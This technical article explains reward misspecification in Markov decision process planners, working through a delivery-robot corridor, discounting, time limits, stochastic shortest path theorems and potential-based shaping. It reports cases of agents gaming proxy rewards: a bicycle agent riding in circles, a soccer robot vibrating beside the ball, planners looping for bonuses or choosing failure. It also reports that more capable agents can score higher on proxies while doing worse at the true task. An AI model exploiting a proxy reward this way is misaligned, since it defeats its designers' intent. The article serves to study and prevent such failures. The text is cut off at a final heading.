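# Reward misspecification in Markov decision process planners: loops, early stopping, unintended optima, and which ways of specifying a task reduce them

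## How a planner turns rewards into behaviour

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task that involves a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It includes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A planner is a program that takes an MDP and looks for the behaviour with the largest total reward. The planner has no other information about what the function's author wanted, so a mistake in the numbers can make it optimal for a robot to drive in circles for ever, or to end a job at once by failing at it. Researchers call such mistakes reward misspecification.

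### The parts of the model

A delivery robot moves along a short corridor with four places in order: an open stairwell, the robot's starting place, a checkpoint and the destination door. Each place is a *state*, a description of the situation at one moment. The robot has two *actions*, forward and back. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state with a given action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999, describes an office robot whose moves might succeed 90% of the time and leave it where it was the other 10%. In the corridor, every move succeeds, to keep the arithmetic short. The door and the stairwell are *terminal states*, where the run ends and no further reward follows.

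The designer wants a delivery and assigns *rewards* of 10 for reaching the door, −5 for falling down the stairwell, 3 for arriving at the checkpoint, and 0 for any other move. The checkpoint reward looks harmless, since passing the checkpoint is progress and earns much less than a delivery.

What happens next in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, so the designer has to include any relevant history in the state. The corridor's states record only where the robot is, so its tenth arrival at the checkpoint earns the same 3 points as its first. Boutilier and colleagues point out that adding history to the state, such as how long a letter has been waiting, requires more states and a clumsier description of the actions.

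A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. (A fixed list of moves is not enough once chance can knock the robot off its route.) The planner compares policies by their expected *return*, the sum of the rewards along a run. Usually it weights that sum by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each later reward once more per step:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

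With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps returns finite. If no reward is larger than R, no return can be larger than R/(1 − γ), which here is 10R. Gao (2021), in a set of university lecture notes titled *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, interprets a γ of 0.9 as a 10% chance at every step that the process ends there.

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count, and changing it can change the optimal policy even when the rewards stay the same. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, a robot earns 3 for each step without an open coffee request and 1 for each step without waiting mail. The robot always succeeds at delivering mail but succeeds at delivering coffee only 30% of the time. With two steps left, the best first move is to pick up the mail. With three steps left, it is to get the coffee, because the robot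 then has time for two delivery attempts. The expected total reward is 2.43 for coffee and 2.0 for mail. With no deadline, the horizon is infinite and the best action depends only on the state.

### Value iteration in the corridor

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under an optimal policy. The Bellman equation ties each state's value to the values of its neighbours:

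V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the transition probability, R is the reward for the move, and a terminal state has value 0. The value of any other state is the expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. *Value iteration* solves these equations by starting with a value of 0 for every state, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side for each state and using the results as the new values. If γ is below 1, the values converge to the only solution, and choosing the best action in each state under those values is an optimal policy.

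Each pass over the states is a sweep. For the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the sweeps run as follows.

| Sweep | Value of start | Value of checkpoint | Best move at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | forward, to the door |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | forward, to the door |
| 3 | 12 | 10.8 | back, to the start |
| limit | 15.8 | 14.2 | back, to the start |

The first sweep looks one step ahead, so the start is worth the 3 points at the checkpoint, and the checkpoint the 10 at the door. In the second sweep, the door's reward reaches the start, which is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Going back from the checkpoint is still worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, less than the 10 for going straight to the door. In the third sweep, going back is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than 10. This is the value of making one detour before delivering, with nothing for stepping back, 2.7 for reaching the checkpoint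 again, and 8.1 for delivering two steps later. Further sweeps add more detours, and in the limit the robot moves back and forth between the start and the checkpoint and never delivers anything.

Moving forward to the door earns 10 and moving back earns 0, so the immediate rewards rank the two moves correctly. The planner still moves back because it maximises the sum of rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, states explicitly that the goal is to maximise cumulative reward, not immediate reward.

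Experts make this mistake too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked experts to write rewards for a small grid world in which an agent should stay fed for as many steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. One expert assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. This is a defensible ranking of individual moments, but the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 a step for being hungry but not thirsty.

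### What makes a reward misspecified

A reward function is misspecified when its optimal policy is not the behaviour its author intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general case, in which a true reward function r* would capture the designer's preferences over outcomes, but those preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates r*. Some differences between the proxy and r* are harmless. If the corridor's bonus were 2 instead of 3, shuttling for ever would be worth about 9.5 from the checkpoint and going to the door would be worth 10, so the robot would deliver. The bonus would still reward reaching checkpoints, which nobody cares about for their own sake, but the optimal policy would be the intended one.

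Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on the environment. If the corridor between the checkpoint and the door is one square longer, delivery is worth 9 from the checkpoint, and the bonus of 2, which was safe in the shorter corridor, produces a loop. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) compare the reward function to a program that takes the MDP as input and outputs a policy. A good program should work on every input, but they argue that reward functions often don't, because their numbers need changing when the environment changes.

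A *loop* is behaviour that revisits the same states forever, or until a time limit, without finishing the task. In *early stopping*, the planner ends the run in failure because continuing would have a lower return. Suppose the designer drops the checkpoint bonus and subtracts 20 from the reward for every move to make the robot hurry. Delivery from the start state then has a return of −20 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = −29. Falling down the stairwell has a return of −25, so the planner sends the robot down the stairwell.

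An optimal plan can also reach the goal state without completing the task, even when it neither loops nor stops early. Suppose the state also records whether the robot is carrying its parcel, the robot can put the parcel down, and each move with the parcel has a reward of −1 to save the battery. With a reward of 10 for reaching the door and no bonus, carrying the parcel there gives a return of 7.1, while leaving it at the start and driving to the door without it gives 8.1. The optimal plan therefore leaves the parcel behind, and the run ends normally when the robot reaches the door.

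Changing a single reward value can make a planner loop or stop early. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses a grid of four columns and three rows with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. The example varies only the reward for each step outside the exits and does not discount future rewards.

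| Reward per step | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | head for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to +1, at some risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | take the longer, safer way round to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk at all, even if that means bumping into walls many times |
| above 0 | avoid both exits for ever |

The top row shows early stopping and the bottom row shows a loop. The policies in the rows between all head for the correct exit but accept different amounts of danger on the way, so a designer who picks a step cost only to encourage speed also sets how much risk the planner accepts. Other step costs produce six more optimal policies.

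### Errors in the reward and errors in the planning

A misspecified reward is only one possible cause of a robot's misbehaviour. The program may have failed to find the optimal policy, or the model of the corridor may be wrong. An incorrect model is always a serious possibility for a learner, which, unlike a planner, does not start with the full model and must discover it, or discover a good policy directly, by acting. A learner that circles the checkpoint may never have found the door. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, similarly distinguishes planning, where the parameters are known, from problems with unknown parameters, where the agent has to balance exploring against using what it already knows.

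When an exact planner computes an optimal policy from an accurate model, any bad behaviour comes from the reward, together with the discount factor and horizon that turn rewards into a return. Booth and colleagues therefore used a planner to test reward functions written by experts. They ran value iteration on each expert's reward function and on a simple reward given only for being fed, then compared how well the two policies did at the real task.

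Weak planning can hide a bad reward. If value iteration in the corridor stops after two sweeps, the robot delivers its parcel. A third sweep improves the planning, but the robot then enters the loop. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported the same pattern in learning agents. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. An exact planner is the most capable case, but real planners often have to approximate because state spaces grow so fast. The six features of the office robot that Boutilier and colleagues describe already give 400 states, and ten more yes-or-no features would give about 400,000. An approximate planner may therefore behave well on a misspecified reward until it has more computing power.

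Much of the research on misspecified rewards concerns reinforcement learning, but any result about which policy is optimal also applies to planners, because optimality depends on the MDP, whatever program solves it. Planning papers tend to use costs instead of rewards, but this makes no difference. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and that designing one is equivalent to designing the other.

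Results about how quickly or reliably an agent learns do not carry over to planners. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of 5,196 reward functions by learned performance changed almost completely when they altered the learning rate, which an exact planner does not have. They found the same for the discount factor γ, but it is unclear how much of that result applies to planners. Changing γ can change the optimal policy, which matters to a planner, but it also changes how well a learner learns, and the rankings mix the two effects. Designers usually add bonuses like the one at the checkpoint because a learner may wander for a long time before it reaches a reward. That reason is weaker for planners, since value iteration carried the door's 10 points back to the start by the second sweep without such help.

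### The alternatives, and the evidence about them

Both textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes rather than particular ways of reaching them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The same chapter states the "reward hypothesis", that maximising an expected sum of rewards can express everything we mean by a goal. Littman and colleagues accept that rewards can control behaviour but doubt that they are a good way to specify it. Most of the proposed replacements for hand-written per-step rewards arise from this disagreement.

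A declared goal specifies which end states count as success without assigning numbers to the steps in between. Planners usually handle it as a stochastic shortest path problem, minimising the expected cost of reaching the goal, and they need some rule for dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses conditions on whole runs, such as "avoid the stairwell until the robot reaches the door". A reward machine is a small finite-state device that tracks what has happened so far and gives rewards accordingly, so the checkpoint could be rewarded only once. Preference-based methods infer a reward from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A planner can also treat the written reward as evidence of intent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) infers a range of possible true rewards from the written one and the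 setting its author had in mind, so that a robot can avoid states where those possibilities disagree. None of these methods is safe by construction, because any objective can be underspecified, meaning that several behaviours satisfy it equally well and some of them are unwelcome.

Proofs can show that a kind of specification prevents a kind of failure in every MDP that meets the stated conditions, but they don't show how often designers meet those conditions. Benchmark runs show what planners do on particular problems, including how long they take.

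Knox and colleagues inspected the reward functions used in 19 publications on autonomous driving. Their method needs no training run, since a reader can often construct two drives and check whether the reward function gives the worse one a higher score. The check takes judgement, because published work does not always state the true objective separately from the hints.

Experiments with people come closest to measuring how often the errors happen, because the experimenters know the intended behaviour and can count departures from it. This requires small tasks with a clear measure of success. Booth and colleagues studied a single grid world, and they acknowledge that specifying such a measure is hard in many real settings.

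## Proofs about loops, early stopping and discounting

Loops and early stopping both occur when one sum of rewards is larger than another, so a few lines of algebra can often predict them. It can also identify a class of tasks in which no looping policy is optimal. Many designers instead use a discount factor or a time limit to keep a planner from running forever, but these protect much less than they seem to.

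### Rewards that a robot can collect again

A delivery robot stands at a checkpoint with two ways out. A one-way circuit brings it back in four steps and gives a reward of 1 on each return. A ten-step corridor leads to the door, where the robot receives a reward of 10 and the run ends. Every other move has a reward of 0.

The reward at step t has weight γᵗ⁻¹. Circling for ever pays 1 at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on, which is a geometric series, while delivery pays once:

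circling = γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³/(1 − γ⁴)

delivering = 10γ⁹

The robot could also make k laps before delivering. Its return is then (1 − γ⁴ᵏ) times the return from circling for ever plus γ⁴ᵏ times the return from delivering at once. This weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two returns, so the planner only has to compare circling for ever with delivering at once.

| Discount factor γ | Return from circling | Return from delivering | Optimal behaviour |
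|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | circle for ever |
| 0.95 | 4.62 | 6.30 | deliver |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 9.14 | circle for ever |
| 0.999 | 249.6 | 9.91 | circle for ever |

The robot delivers only if γ is between about 0.72 and 0.97. At lower values, the door is so far away that its discounted reward hardly counts. At higher values, the rewards from the laps add up to more than the reward for delivery. A designer who raises γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the planner look further ahead therefore stops the robot from delivering.

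The general rule has the same form. If a bonus b is available every n steps, and a final reward G is d steps away, circling is better when

b > Gγᵈ⁻ⁿ(1 − γⁿ)

The factor in brackets shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1, so any positive bonus causes a loop once γ is close enough to 1. In the example, the largest bonus that avoids a loop is about 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.04 at γ = 0.999. Raising the delivery reward also prevents the loop, but for a bonus of 1 it would have to be 27 at γ = 0.99 and 252 at γ = 0.999.

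Without discounting, k laps followed by a delivery earn k + 10. No plan is best, because adding another lap always earns more. Requiring the robot to deliver eventually doesn't help. Koenig (1997) notes in a doctoral thesis on robot planning, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, that if a robot can be sure of completing a cycle with positive total reward, it is optimal to keep cycling for arbitrarily long before reaching the goal.

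A repeatable reward can come from a type of step rather than a particular place. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a grid in which each step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps taken towards the goal, so an agent can increase it without limit by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, and it has no reason ever to arrive.

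### When failing costs less than finishing

Now remove the checkpoint's reward and the reward for delivery, and charge the robot 1 for every step. The door is still ten steps away, but there is a pit one step away. Falling in ends the run and carries a penalty P on top of the cost of the step. Without discounting, the two returns are

door = −10

pit = −1 − P

The pit is better than the door whenever its penalty P is below 9, because reaching the door takes nine extra steps at a penalty of 1 each. A penalty of 5 is therefore too small to make the door better, even though it is five times the penalty for a step.

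With a step cost c, a reward G for reaching a goal d steps away, and a penalty P for a failure f steps away, failing gives a higher return when c(d − f) > P + G. The penalty needed to prevent this therefore depends on the building's layout. With a step cost of 1, no delivery reward and a pit one step away, a penalty of 20 is enough when the door is ten steps away, but if the door is 30 steps away the robot jumps into the pit. Unreliable movement has the same effect as extra distance. If each move succeeds only half the time, both journeys take twice as long on average, and with the door ten steps away the threshold for P doubles from 9 to 18.

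Discounting helps a little here because it reduces the weight of later steps. At γ = 0.95, the total penalty for walking to the door falls from 10 to 8.03, so the pit is better only if P is below about 7.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A programmer might shift all the rewards by the same amount, perhaps to convert a scale from −1 to 0 into one from 0 to 1. In a discounted task that never ends, this is harmless. Adding c to every reward adds

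c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. If a run can end after T steps, the shift adds only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting. A positive constant then favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs. Knox gives the condition under which a shift is safe: from each state, all possible runs must have the same length. Tasks with a goal state or a failure state normally violate it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, by contrast, never changes the optimal policies.

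One constant can produce all three behaviours. Suppose the door is ten steps away and has a reward of 10, the pit is one step away and has a reward of −5, all other moves have a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot can also wander forever.

| Constant added to every reward | Door | Pit | Wandering for ever | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 | −4 | +∞ | wander |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 | go to the door |
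| −1 | 0 | −6 | −∞ | go to the door |
| −2 | −10 | −7 | −∞ | fall into the pit |

The optimal policy for the grid in Russell and Norvig's textbook changes in the same way between the highest and lowest step rewards, though the exit rewards stay fixed.

A finished run can be treated as one that continues forever in a terminal state with a reward of 0 per step. If the designer added c to those zeros as well, every discounted return would again rise by c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of policies would stay the same. In practice, designers leave the zeros unchanged, so a positive reward for an ordinary step makes continuing better than having finished, whether or not they intended it.

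Shifting every reward in Knox's grid down by 1 gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. A path that returns to its starting point must include at least one step that is not towards the goal, so every loop now has a negative total reward and the best policy is to go straight to the goal. Knox still classes this reward as misaligned, because the designer has to know in advance which steps lead to the goal. If someone moves the goal, the reward directs the agent to the wrong place.

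### Conditions that rule out loops

Planning researchers have studied this question in stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), where the planner minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal, without discounting. The robot stays at the goal once it arrives and incurs no further cost. A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise, so a policy with any chance of looping for ever is improper.

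Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, set two conditions:

1. At least one policy is proper.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

They proved that, with finitely many states and actions, these conditions guarantee an optimal policy that is proper. The Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting values.

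Suppose there are n states besides the goal. From any of them, a proper policy gives the robot at least some chance ε > 0 of reaching the goal within n steps. The chance that it is still travelling after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected length of the journey is at most n/ε steps and the expected cost is finite from every state.

Looping, by contrast, must have infinite cost. Condition 2 requires an improper policy to have infinite cost from at least one state, and this rules out finite-cost loops everywhere. If such a loop existed, a policy could follow it where it occurs and follow a proper policy everywhere else. This combined policy would be improper, yet its cost would be finite from every state, which condition 2 forbids. A policy therefore has infinite cost from every state in which it can no longer reach the goal, and the proper policy does better there.

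This still doesn't show that a best policy exists. We can prove that by starting from any proper policy, computing its cost from each state, and using those costs to find and switch to actions with a lower total cost. The new policy's accumulated cost never exceeds a fixed bound, but an improper policy's eventually would, so the new policy is also proper. Each round of switching lowers the cost from at least one state and raises it from none. Since there are finitely many policies, the process must stop, and it stops at an optimal policy.

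When actions are deterministic, the two conditions require every state to have a path to the goal and every cycle to have a positive total cost. Single steps within a cycle may still give a reward. The robot's circuit gives a reward of 1 and takes four steps. With a step cost of 0.2, each lap gains 0.2 overall, so the robot circles forever. Raising the step cost to 0.3 makes each lap lose 0.2, and the theorem guarantees that the optimal policy ends the run. Francis-Staite uses a simpler safeguard, a minimum positive cost for every step. Condition 2 then holds automatically, because a policy that never finishes adds at least that minimum to its total cost at every step.

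The theorem does not rule out early stopping. An SSP has a single state that ends the run, and if a designer uses it for both the door and the pit, falling into the pit counts as reaching the goal. With a step cost of 1 and a pit penalty of 5, both conditions hold and the optimal proper policy is to fall into the pit.

The designer could instead have the robot stay in the pit and receive a penalty at every step. The total penalty for falling in is then infinite, but the pit is also a dead end, so no policy reaches the goal from every state and condition 1 fails. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out that value iteration then fails to converge. They consider condition 1 a serious restriction because robots work in buildings with staircases.

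### Cycles that cost nothing

If the step cost is exactly 0.25, a lap of the circuit costs 1 and pays 1. Delivery has a total cost of 2.5 − 10 = −7.5, so it is clearly better than circling at a cost of 0. The planner can nevertheless go wrong. Treating a whole lap as one move, the Bellman equation for the cost J at the checkpoint is

J = min(J, −7.5)

The correct solution is −7.5, but every number below −7.5, such as −8 or −20, also satisfies the equation. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use a similar example to show that their result fails if condition 2 is relaxed even slightly.

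If value iteration starts from 0, it reaches −7.5 in one sweep. If it starts from −20, it stays there, and the planner chooses circling at −20 over delivering at −7.5. A starting value this low is plausible. Kolobov and colleagues explain that heuristic search planners start from estimates no higher than the true costs so that they can ignore many states that an optimal plan never visits. On problems with free cycles, these planners need an additional repair such as trap elimination.

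Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, reduce the problem to one state, where the robot can either stay at cost *a* or move to the goal at cost *b*.

| Cost of staying, a | Cost of leaving, b | Optimal policy | Solutions of the Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | any | leave | b |
| zero | negative | leave | b and every lower number |
| zero | positive | stay for ever | b and every lower number |
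| negative | any | stay for ever | none |

The checkpoint with a step cost of 0.25 belongs in the second row, where the written costs are right and only the computation can fail. The third row is a specification error, because a designer who assigns a cost of 5 to opening the door and 0 to waiting has made it optimal to wait for ever. Value iteration finds that policy's cost of 0 if it starts from 0, but settles on 5, the cost of leaving, if it starts from 5 or more. The robot might therefore open the door as intended, but only because of the starting value someone chose.

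Bertsekas and Yu fix both cases by adding a small cost δ to every step. Waiting forever then has infinite cost, so the optimal policy is proper. As δ approaches 0, the optimal cost approaches that of the best proper policy under the original costs. The method requires a proper policy to exist and the original optimal cost to be finite. It therefore cannot fix the fourth row, where staying still has a negative cost at every step even after a small δ is added.

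Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, build the requirement to finish into the problem by searching only for the lowest-cost proper policy. They assume that every state has a path to the goal and that no "transition cycle" has negative cost, though zero-cost cycles are allowed. A transition cycle extends the idea of a cycle to actions with uncertain outcomes. It is a pattern of actions whose expected flow into each state equals the flow out of it.

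A computer can check both requirements before planning, the path with a graph search and the cycle with a linear program. The cycle check would detect the profitable circuit at the checkpoint, but it cannot detect early stopping, because a fall into a terminal pit involves no cycle.

### Discounting as a patch

Discounting keeps returns finite but weakens the SSP guarantee. Guillot and Stauffer note that a discounted MDP is a special case of an SSP, in which each step has a 1 − γ chance of ending the process by moving straight to the target. Every policy is then proper, even one that circles for ever, because a random stop eventually ends the run. The theorem still guarantees an optimal policy that reaches the target, but a random stop now counts as reaching it. At γ = 0.99, a robot on the circuit reaches the target after 100 steps on average without ever going near the door.

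Discounting can also make a planner choose a plan that risks permanent failure over a safe one. Suppose every step has a cost of 1, and a robot can reach the door by a safe route in 30 steps or by a shortcut in two. On the first step of the shortcut, the robot has a 10% chance of falling down a staircase. If it falls, it cannot climb out, and the cost of 1 per step continues forever. Without discounting, the shortcut has infinite expected cost, so the planner chooses the safe route. At γ = 0.99, the total cost of staying at the bottom of the stairs forever is only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The shortcut's expected cost is then 11.8 and the safe route's is 26.0, so the planner chooses the shortcut.

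*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) proves that if the designer penalizes each step and doesn't discount rewards, the plan with the highest expected reward always reaches the goal, provided any plan from the start state always does. Discounting removes this guarantee, whether the designer penalizes each step or gives a reward only at the goal.

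They explain this by saying that discounting acts like a taste for risk. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, a run that takes k steps has a return of γᵏ⁻¹. The return falls steeply at first and then flattens out as k grows, so the gain from a chance of arriving very early can outweigh the loss from an equal chance of arriving very late. In Koenig's thesis, one plan reaches the goal at a cost of 1 half the time and otherwise gets stuck forever, while another always reaches it at a cost of 3. If each unit of cost halves the value of arriving, the risky plan scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the reliable plan scores 0.5³ = 0.125.

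The same effect can change which of two plans scores higher, even when both are certain to reach the goal. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes either 2 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 11. With a reward of 1 at the door and γ = 0.99, the 10-step route scores slightly higher, at 0.914 against 0.908. At γ = 0.9, the variable route scores higher, at 0.518 against 0.387, so a designer who wanted the shortest average delivery time would get the wrong route.

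Koenig gives a larger example in which a robot arranges coloured blocks, and moving one block onto another fails nine times out of ten. One plan takes exactly six minutes. Another takes 21 minutes on average but can finish in three with luck. The six-minute plan is optimal when the discount factor per minute is above about 0.39, and the 21-minute plan is optimal when it is below about 0.01. Few designers would discount that steeply, so discounting is more likely to cause a smaller distortion, like the one between the two routes.

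Koenig and Liu also offer a remedy, which is to delete, before planning starts, the states from which the goal is unreachable. Koenig's version also deletes every action that could lead to one of those states, which removes the shortcut past the staircase. If the only reward is at the goal and every remaining state can reach it, a policy that is optimal under discounting has some chance of reaching the goal from every state. A policy with no chance of reaching it from some state would have a value of 0 there, so switching to one with some chance would be an improvement. This proof no longer applies if the designer adds a checkpoint bonus, because circling then has a positive value.

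Choosing γ carefully does not solve the problem either. Raising it to 0.997 makes the planner take the safe route round the staircase, but it also makes the robot at the checkpoint circle for ever. Lowering it leaves distant outcomes with little weight. Knox calculates that, for a car that makes ten decisions a second, a reward loses 90% of its weight after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9 and after 23 seconds at γ = 0.99.

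Knox advises against discounting in tasks that end. Without discounting, a repeatable bonus is easier to notice, because the value at the checkpoint keeps rising by 1 every four sweeps and value iteration never converges. The bonus itself still has to be fixed.

### Time limits as a patch

A time limit also keeps every sum finite, but circling still adds reward. Suppose the robot at the checkpoint has 100 steps, with no discounting and no step cost. If the planner's state includes a clock, the optimal plan is to make 22 laps and then deliver the parcel to the door at step 98, which is 88 steps later than necessary. This earns 32, compared with 10 for delivering at once and 25 for circling until time runs out. If the designer raises the checkpoint bonus to 5, the optimal plan never delivers the parcel, because 25 laps earn 125, while 22 laps and a delivery earn 120.

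If the state doesn't include a clock, the robot cannot plan to leave after the 22nd lap. A policy that picks one action for each state must either send the robot to the door immediately, for a total reward of 10, or keep it on the circuit until the step limit, for 25, so the planner chooses the circuit. Any limit of 44 steps or more gives the same result.

A limit also caps the cost of failure. In the staircase example, a robot that falls on its first step incurs a cost of at most 100. The shortcut's expected cost is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, compared with 30 for the safe route, so the planner again chooses the shortcut.

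Some planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first move and then plan again, so the end of the lookahead keeps moving forward. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the best plan at the checkpoint always begins with a lap and ends with a delivery. After the lap, the planner again looks 100 steps ahead and finds the same plan, so the robot keeps doing laps and never delivers.

A short lookahead can cause a loop even when the reward is correctly specified. At γ = 0.95, delivering is optimal, but a planner that looks only nine steps ahead can complete two laps in that time and cannot reach the door, so it circles. When a calculation stops before the task has ended, Knox recommends including the discounted value of the state where it stopped. With accurate values for those states, the planner would choose the door.

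## Proofs about bonuses for progress and other substitute rewards

Neither discounting nor a time limit repairs a bad bonus, so the designer has to rewrite it or leave it out. Designers add *shaping bonuses*, extra rewards for progress, mainly to keep learning agents from wandering. A planner's reward function may also include them, either because someone reused it from a learning experiment or because the planner looks too few steps ahead to find the goal.

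### The bicycle and the football

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, their reward function paid for progress towards the goal and charged nothing for riding in the opposite direction. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what happened: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. Part of every circle leads towards the goal and earns a reward, and the rest costs nothing, so every lap makes a profit. (Later accounts often place the circles around the goal.)

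*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a second case from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. A soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly.

Both agents were learners, but a planner with the bicycle's reward function would also circle whenever the laps were worth more than reaching the goal, as the delivery robot does at its checkpoint.

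Klassen simplifies the bicycle example to a row of positions leading to a goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each move, and no discounting. Adding 3 for each move towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the agent loses 2 each time, as it did without the bonus.

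### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains the potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

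Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same weight, so the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is 0 if the run ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks to 0 if the run never ends and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the bonuses change the return from s₀ by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the optimal policies stay optimal. This holds even when actions are unreliable, because the potentials cancel in each individual run.

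In the four-place corridor, with γ = 0.9, the designer can replace the 3 points for each arrival at the checkpoint with a potential of 3 there and 0 everywhere else. The agent then gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points for arriving at the checkpoint and loses 3 for leaving it.

| Behaviour from the start | Return with no bonus | With 3 points per arrival | With a potential of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver at once | 9 | 12 | 9 |
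| make one detour, then deliver | 7.3 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| shuttle for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The deduction of 3 for leaving also applies to the step through the door, which now gives a reward of 7 instead of 10. The deduction is needed even though it penalises the robot for finishing, because without it a delivery would keep a bonus that the original task does not contain.

Without discounting, a cycle earns no net bonus because it begins and ends at the same potential, and people sometimes explain the theorem this way. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that with discounting, the steps of a cycle can earn positive bonuses, and that the proof establishes only that looping cannot raise the return relative to the original task. In the corridor, for example, potentials of −15.8 at the start and −14.2 at the checkpoint give a bonus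 of 3 for every arrival at the checkpoint and nothing for stepping back, exactly like the original faulty bonus. But they also give 14.2 for stepping from the checkpoint to the door, which is what endless shuttling would have earned from there, so the robot loses no bonus by delivering.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. A bonus that is safe for every set of transition probabilities and every original reward must have the potential-based form, apart from rescaling the whole reward. Other bonuses can be safe in a particular building. For example, a bonus of 2 was safe in the short corridor until the door moved one square further away.

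The theorem shows that a potential-based bonus preserves optimal behaviour, even when that behaviour is unwanted. If the original reward already makes it optimal for the robot to circle or jump down the stairwell, it will still be optimal after the bonus is added.

A planner can also use the same hints without touching the reward. Suppose value iteration runs on the reward with the bonus, starting from 0. After every sweep, its values equal those of value iteration on the original reward, started from Φ, minus Φ(s):

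max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R + γV(s′)] − Φ(s)

The two computations choose the same actions throughout. Bahrpeyma describes a similar equivalence for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. A designer with a good guess about which states are promising can therefore supply it as starting values. An error in the guess makes the computation take longer but, with γ below 1, cannot change the final policy.

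### Where the cancellation fails

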